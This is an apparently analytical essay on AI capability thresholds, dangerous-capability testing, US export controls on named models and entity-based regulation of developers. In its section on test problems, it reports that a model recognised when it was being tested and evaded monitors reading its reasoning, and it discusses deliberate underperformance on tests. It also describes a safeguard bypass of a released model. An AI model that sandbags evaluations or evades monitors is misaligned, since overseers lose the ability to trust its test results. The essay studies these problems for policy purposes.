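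A judgement about whether a model has reached a threshold can change within weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model had reached Critical, its higher threshold, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, further tests convinced the company that the model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached it. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections.

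Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Crossing the threshold therefore made release conditional on safeguards. An export control based on the same threshold could likewise require a licence instead of banning the export.

As a safety margin, Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that staff should have warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. If staff conclude that a model that has reached the alert threshold is still far from dangerous, they may move the threshold.

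### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the best public evidence on how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and were either short or limited to ten people or fewer. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together model a procedure used to make viruses.

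The AI models made no significant difference to the main result. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (five people) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large help.

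The trial was too small to detect even a fairly big effect on finishing the whole set. If ten people in the AI group had finished, about twice the rate of the internet group, a standard test would still have given about an 18 percent probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, and much weaker evidence about Opus 5.5, which came out more than a year later.

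### Why a high score may not help a beginner

When Hong and colleagues ran their trial, the best models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Such scores may not carry over to the laboratory, partly because a test supplies the question. A beginner whose cells have died may not know which details to give the model, or which of several plausible answers is right. A beginner also has to carry out the advice by hand, and sometimes keep a long series of tasks on schedule.

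If the steps of a procedure succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of success at each step. For example, a procedure might have four steps that depend on knowledge and a fifth that depends on manual skill. If a beginner succeeds half the time at each of the first four but only 5 percent of the time at the last, the chance of finishing is 0.5⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.3 percent. If a model raises success at each of the first four steps to 90 percent but doesn't help with the fifth, the chance becomes 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3.3 percent.

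In this example, the model makes success ten times as likely, but the beginner still fails 97 times out of 100. Someone who reads only the test scores would think the model more useful than it is. A trial with 77 people in each group would probably produce two or three successes at most and no statistically significant difference. The companies' definitions don't establish whether a tenfold rise from a very low base counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help, which depends on how many people might try.

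### Problems with the tests

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own policy and found that its testers had sometimes left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

Anthropic's first policy had also called for a buffer between a tested model and the danger level, equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, testing a model without step-by-step reasoning could by itself have used up the whole buffer on many tests. Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer, and dropped the sixfold figure. It now says it can't specify in advance which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

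Because testers may fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound. Fine-tuning the model during the test, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, brings the result closer to what an attacker could achieve, but a determined attacker may still get more out of the model after its release.

Another problem arises when the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of this awareness than the previous model and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make a low score harder to trust, but they don't show that Astra hid any knowledge of biology, since a model can recognise a test without deliberately doing badly on it.

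Under its framework, if a model deliberately underperformed on a test, OpenAI would either use elicitation methods that overcome this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Fine-tuning could again help, at least on questions that a program can mark quickly, because it rewards the model for giving correct answers it has been withholding.

Tests can also become too easy. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The test therefore can't distinguish Astra from a more capable model. OpenAI also used private tests and expert assessments, but those are harder for outsiders to repeat.

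Easy tests are mainly useful for showing that a weak model is below a threshold. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing cells is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work, but one that answers them all may still be unable to. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but can't establish that it has. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

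This cautious policy works well enough when the consequence is an extra filter on the company's own servers. The filter may inconvenience a few biologists, but most customers won't notice it. The same caution would be much more burdensome in an export law, because every uncertain model would need a licence. Uncertainty is also growing about whether models can automate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for this capability, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

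Better evidence takes longer to produce. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February. Anthropic used to repeat its full assessment every three months, but extended the interval to six months after finding that the shorter one led its teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing. If a government required a trial like Hong's for every new model, it would often receive the results after the developer had replaced the model.

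### Who checks the developer?

The companies write the thresholds, choose the tests and interpret the results. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its higher biology threshold, saying that the new wording would better match the threat it was worried about. Six months later it judged that Mythos 5.2 was below the revised threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the wording so that the model would fall below the threshold, but an exporter under a public control list can't rewrite an entry before classifying its product.

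Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that critics said it had promised governments. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, shows that by July 2025 Google had published biology and chemistry results for that model, while Anthropic had reported ten or more such evaluations for Claude 4 Opus. It lists none for DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone could download. An importing country that relied on developers' own findings would therefore have had the least information about DeepSeek R1, which was also one of the hardest models for it to control.

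In August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported a Financial Times story that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does the testing, in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

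Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, but the companies' policies give them a limited role. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. OpenAI uses outside testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testers are "available and feasible".

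Some developers have recently gone further than these minimum commitments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November. These arrangements should make it harder for a company to ignore a bad result, but they depend on the company's consent. METR can't test a model if the developer neither grants it access nor publishes the weights.

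### Could an exporter or a customs officer apply such a threshold?

A customs officer could not test whether an AI model meets a capability threshold, though for a rocket a calculation would be enough. An officer who found a file of weights on a laptop would have to load it onto suitable chips, remove the model's refusals, give it tools and run tests written by specialists in biological weapons. The officer would then have to judge whether a better team could have got stronger results from the model.

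A large developer could apply the threshold to its own models, since it already has the staff and much of the evidence. Most other exporters have neither. For example, a small French company might fine-tune an open-weight model to advise farm vets and want to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. If the law required the company to prove that its model was below OpenAI's High threshold, it would have to hire one of the few laboratories able to test for biological weapons risks, because it would have no such expertise itself. The bill could easily exceed the value of the sale.

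The law would also have to specify how thoroughly to test a model. In the made-up example above, two laboratories could test the same file honestly and reach different results. One that only removed refusals would report 27 percent and clear the model, while one that added web search would report 34 percent, which would mean the model needed a licence. A prosecutor could hardly send an exporter to prison for relying on the first result unless the law had specified the tools, the time allowed and the passing score. Publishing those details would make the threshold more certain, but would also let developers train their models to score just below it.

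A government could take over the testing and publish its findings in a register, where exporters could look up a model about as easily as they check an item list. Officers could compare a file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the fingerprints in the register. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so neither the vets' model nor a version that somebody had trained on virology would match an entry.

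## Government orders that name a model, and rules aimed at developers

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, placed two AI models under export controls by naming them in a letter to Anthropic, without using a compute threshold or a published test. Export lawyers call this an is-informed letter, because the government uses it to inform one company that specified exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China. The letters often come before a public rule.

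### The order and its withdrawal

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was unusually good at hacking and had kept it from wide release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block tasks such as finding flaws in software. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

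Amazon then found a way around the safeguards, and its warning reached the White House. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who says Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

The letter told Anthropic to obtain a licence before it sent "the Mythos or Fable models" to any other country or gave any foreign person access to them, wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the letter's wording from a Bloomberg story. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched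 off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* points out that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials were now considering the user as well as the model.

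Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, in which he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He did not say what level of risk would have been too high.

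### What the two names covered

The order was in effect an item list with two entries. The sentence that imposed the licence requirement contained no technical test and no reference to successors, modified versions or other companies' models. The order bound only the company that received it.

| Model | Did the order cover it? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 with stricter filters | Yes, until Lutnick withdrew the order |
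| A later version called Fable 6 | Probably, because the sentence gave no version numbers |
| The same weights under a new product name | Unclear |
| A version of Fable fine-tuned for one customer | Unclear |
| A small model that another company trained on Fable's answers | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | No |

The unclear cases depend on whether "Mythos" and "Fable" meant the weights or the products. Anthropic had little reason to test this, since Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties and could have sent another letter the same day. That speed is the main advantage of naming a model. States took more than two years after the Salisbury poisoning to add the Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules, whereas Lutnick named two models in an afternoon. But officials have to notice each new version, and they need a company that can act on the letter. If Anthropic had published the weights,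 thousands of people might have had copies, and a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped them from fine-tuning or sharing the model.

Even when an order named a model, customers could not always be sure whether they were using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check model names, aliases and the rules their software uses to route requests between models. A sales program that automatically used Anthropic's latest model could have been using Fable 5 without anyone choosing it.

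The June order covered two products for nearly every buyer in the world, unlike the American ban of 1978, which covered nearly any product but applied only to sales to South Africa's military and police.

### Was the model an item, and was using it an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

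Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process in the same section of the Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

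The second power, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, is a catch-all clause that lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used the clause to restrict users everywhere, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. A control limited to those countries might have been easy to evade, since a Chinese agency can open an account through a company in another country. But the same argument would justify a worldwide control on almost any online service that a foreign intelligence agency might want to use.

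Both powers also depend on a model being something the export regulations cover. The regulations define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any item for which Mythos was required. The word "models" has been in the definition since at least 1996 and was not written with AI models in mind. The department might have had a better argument if it had called Mythos software, which the regulations also cover.

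It is even less clear that using a model remotely is an export. A customer who queries Fable receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, although legislators sometimes write bills to confirm powers an agency already claims.

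The November 2026 chip rule largely avoids this problem, because it requires a licence for the chips going into a data centre and not for each customer's use of them. Morrison Foerster classifies the rule as an end-use control on the hardware.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It asked the court to cancel the order and, as The Next Web (2026) reported, planned to seek an injunction. The government withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they were lawful, so the department could try the same method again.

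### The evidence behind the order

The letter expressed a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but it did not explain the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials described the bypass only verbally.

Anthropic objected that the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic also said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. It doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to bypass, and argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall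 a model, no leading company could release one.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this account, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The objection about other models matters most in judging the control. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, an attacker could switch models, and the order mainly deprived legitimate users of Fable. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

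The government could reply that a demonstration shows only the minimum that a bypass can do. The same method might have unlocked far more in Fable than in a weaker model, and Anthropic had told the public how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who said the company had in effect written the government's legal case for it. Whether the order was justified depends on what else the bypass could have unlocked, and neither side published enough evidence to settle that.

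Naming one company's products also invited suspicion about the government's motive. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms allowing their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote in June that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. If the government had published a threshold, outsiders could at least have asked whether Fable exceeded it and its rivals did not.

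### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to promise a gentler approach. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, these agencies would also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

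This is a capability threshold, but the public can't read it. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, and it reveals less to foreign governments about what American agencies fear. But it also prevents a company from classifying its own model. In Kaplow's terms, the government may have settled the content of a rule beforehand, yet for the company it works like a standard.

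The framework that followed in August remained unpublished. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported, citing people briefed on the framework, that it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the briefing as saying that the last two terms had no clear definition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September quoted a source who summed up the government's message to companies as "you know what I mean".

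That may be good enough for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which talk to officials all the time and know when they are about to release their best model. It is less useful to a small company that has fine-tuned a good model to be excellent at hacking. The company may not consider its model state of the art, and may not know whom to ask.

The condition that a model be closed-source leaves out the models that outsiders can change most freely. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly avoids restricting open models after their release. The framework also relies on companies that want the US government's goodwill, so it was unlikely to cover Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. This might cover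 American developers before they publish a model, but it would not restrain someone who downloads the model and trains it further.

### Licensing in practice

The executive order said that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, August) argued that the government had created such a requirement anyway. The main evidence, besides the Anthropic letter, is what happened to GPT-5.6.

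On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

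Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licensing system but that together they do. He says the framework is voluntary on paper, but the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to any company that declines to take part. He infers the threat from the order of events. OpenAI delayed a broad release until officials agreed, and it described that decision as cooperation. Conner's inference is still reasonable, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products in one evening.

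An ordinary licensing system would have given OpenAI more information. OpenAI had no public criteria, no deadline and no obvious route of appeal, whereas companies that sold goods to Iraq in 2002 had a published list and fixed deadlines. Conner warns that a government with such discretion could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or choose political allies as trusted partners. There may also be a constitutional problem, because if American courts treat a model's output as protected speech, they are likely to require clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review before they accept a licensing scheme.

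*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

### What legislation would have to define

Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner mentions two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

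Any such law must say which models it covers. Conner describes frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of today's most advanced ones. This definition is very close to the EU's and has the same weakness, since a dangerous model can drop out of it as others improve.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle a different part of the definition, which is whether using an item over the internet can require a licence. It would not settle whether an AI model is such an item.

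Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a technical description of the models that worry it, under the temporary class of controls once used for imagery software. Every developer would then know the criteria, and the same entry would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. But the government would have to define its concern about hacking in measurable terms, which it had avoided by naming two products.

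### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball had proposed a different approach a year before the June order. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, not to particular models or uses. They compare AI companies with banks, because the safety of a bank's products depends on how the bank behaves every day. Regulators can approve drugs separately, by contrast, because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

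The sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Small companies would be exempt. Companies' budgets change more slowly than their models, and legislators understand budgets better than training methods.

Part of the case is that compute thresholds have weaknesses. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that a California bill had proposed. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether repeated work should count twice when a training run crashes and restarts. They ask, too, whether a law should cover a model trained below the threshold if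 it uses a more efficient design that the developer's larger model, trained above the threshold, invented.

They also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger. If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one. A company covered because of its budget would stay covered whether or not it tested for dangerous abilities.

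Another advantage of an entity-based law is that nobody has to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Suppose a covered company fine-tunes an old model on laboratory manuals, and the model becomes much better at explaining failed experiments. Under EU guidelines or an export list, lawyers might argue over whether this is a new model. Under an entity-based law, the company would have to regularly report major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using. It would also have to report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

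Such a law could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies. Or it might create a danger by letting a model that is good at acting independently work with a weaker one that knows a lot about pathogens. A rule that examined each model separately could miss both problems.

Under the proposal, officials would still have to decide which gains are "substantial" and which research counts towards the billion dollars. A company that spends $2 billion a year on driverless cars would say, perhaps rightly, that its research is not aimed at general ability. But a mistake about one model would matter less than under a list, since a company's other work would usually keep it above the threshold.

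A company could also try to divide its spending among affiliates. Three affiliates that each spent $400 million would all be below the limit, though together they spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one. There are only a few leading AI developers, so regulators would probably notice such a split.

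An entity-based law would have addressed one complaint about the June order, because it would have given OpenAI and Google the same duties as Anthropic. It would not have settled the dispute over the bypass. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before the release, and a duty to report would not have defined how serious a bypass must be to justify a shutdown.

### People below the billion-dollar line

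A spending threshold is a poor way to find people who alter open-weight models. Seven chip-hours of fine-tuning nearly doubled a Qwen model's score in contest mathematics, and would cost about $28 at $4 per chip-hour. A billion dollars is about 3,400 times the cost of the computing that DeepSeek used to turn its base model into R1.

Some people who make such changes work for companies that spend over a billion dollars on other research. But criminal groups, university laboratories and small start-ups do not spend that much, so a law with this trigger would not apply to them, however dangerous their models became.

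The law could still apply to a large developer's decision to publish the weights. It could require the company to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to report the results before release. That is the last point at which a regulator has one identifiable company to deal with. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers "lose control" once they publish. If the developer is in China, an American law may not be enforceable against it even before publication.

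Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the best ones. They still think the leading companies would need special rules, because the most capable systems would bring risks of their own. For everything else, they admit they have no "very good answer". Strict controls on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. They put more trust in protecting power grids, hospitals and other essential services against attack, partly by using the best AI models. The June order had taken one such model, Mythos 5, from the people who defend those services, and the trusted partners waited two weeks to get it back.
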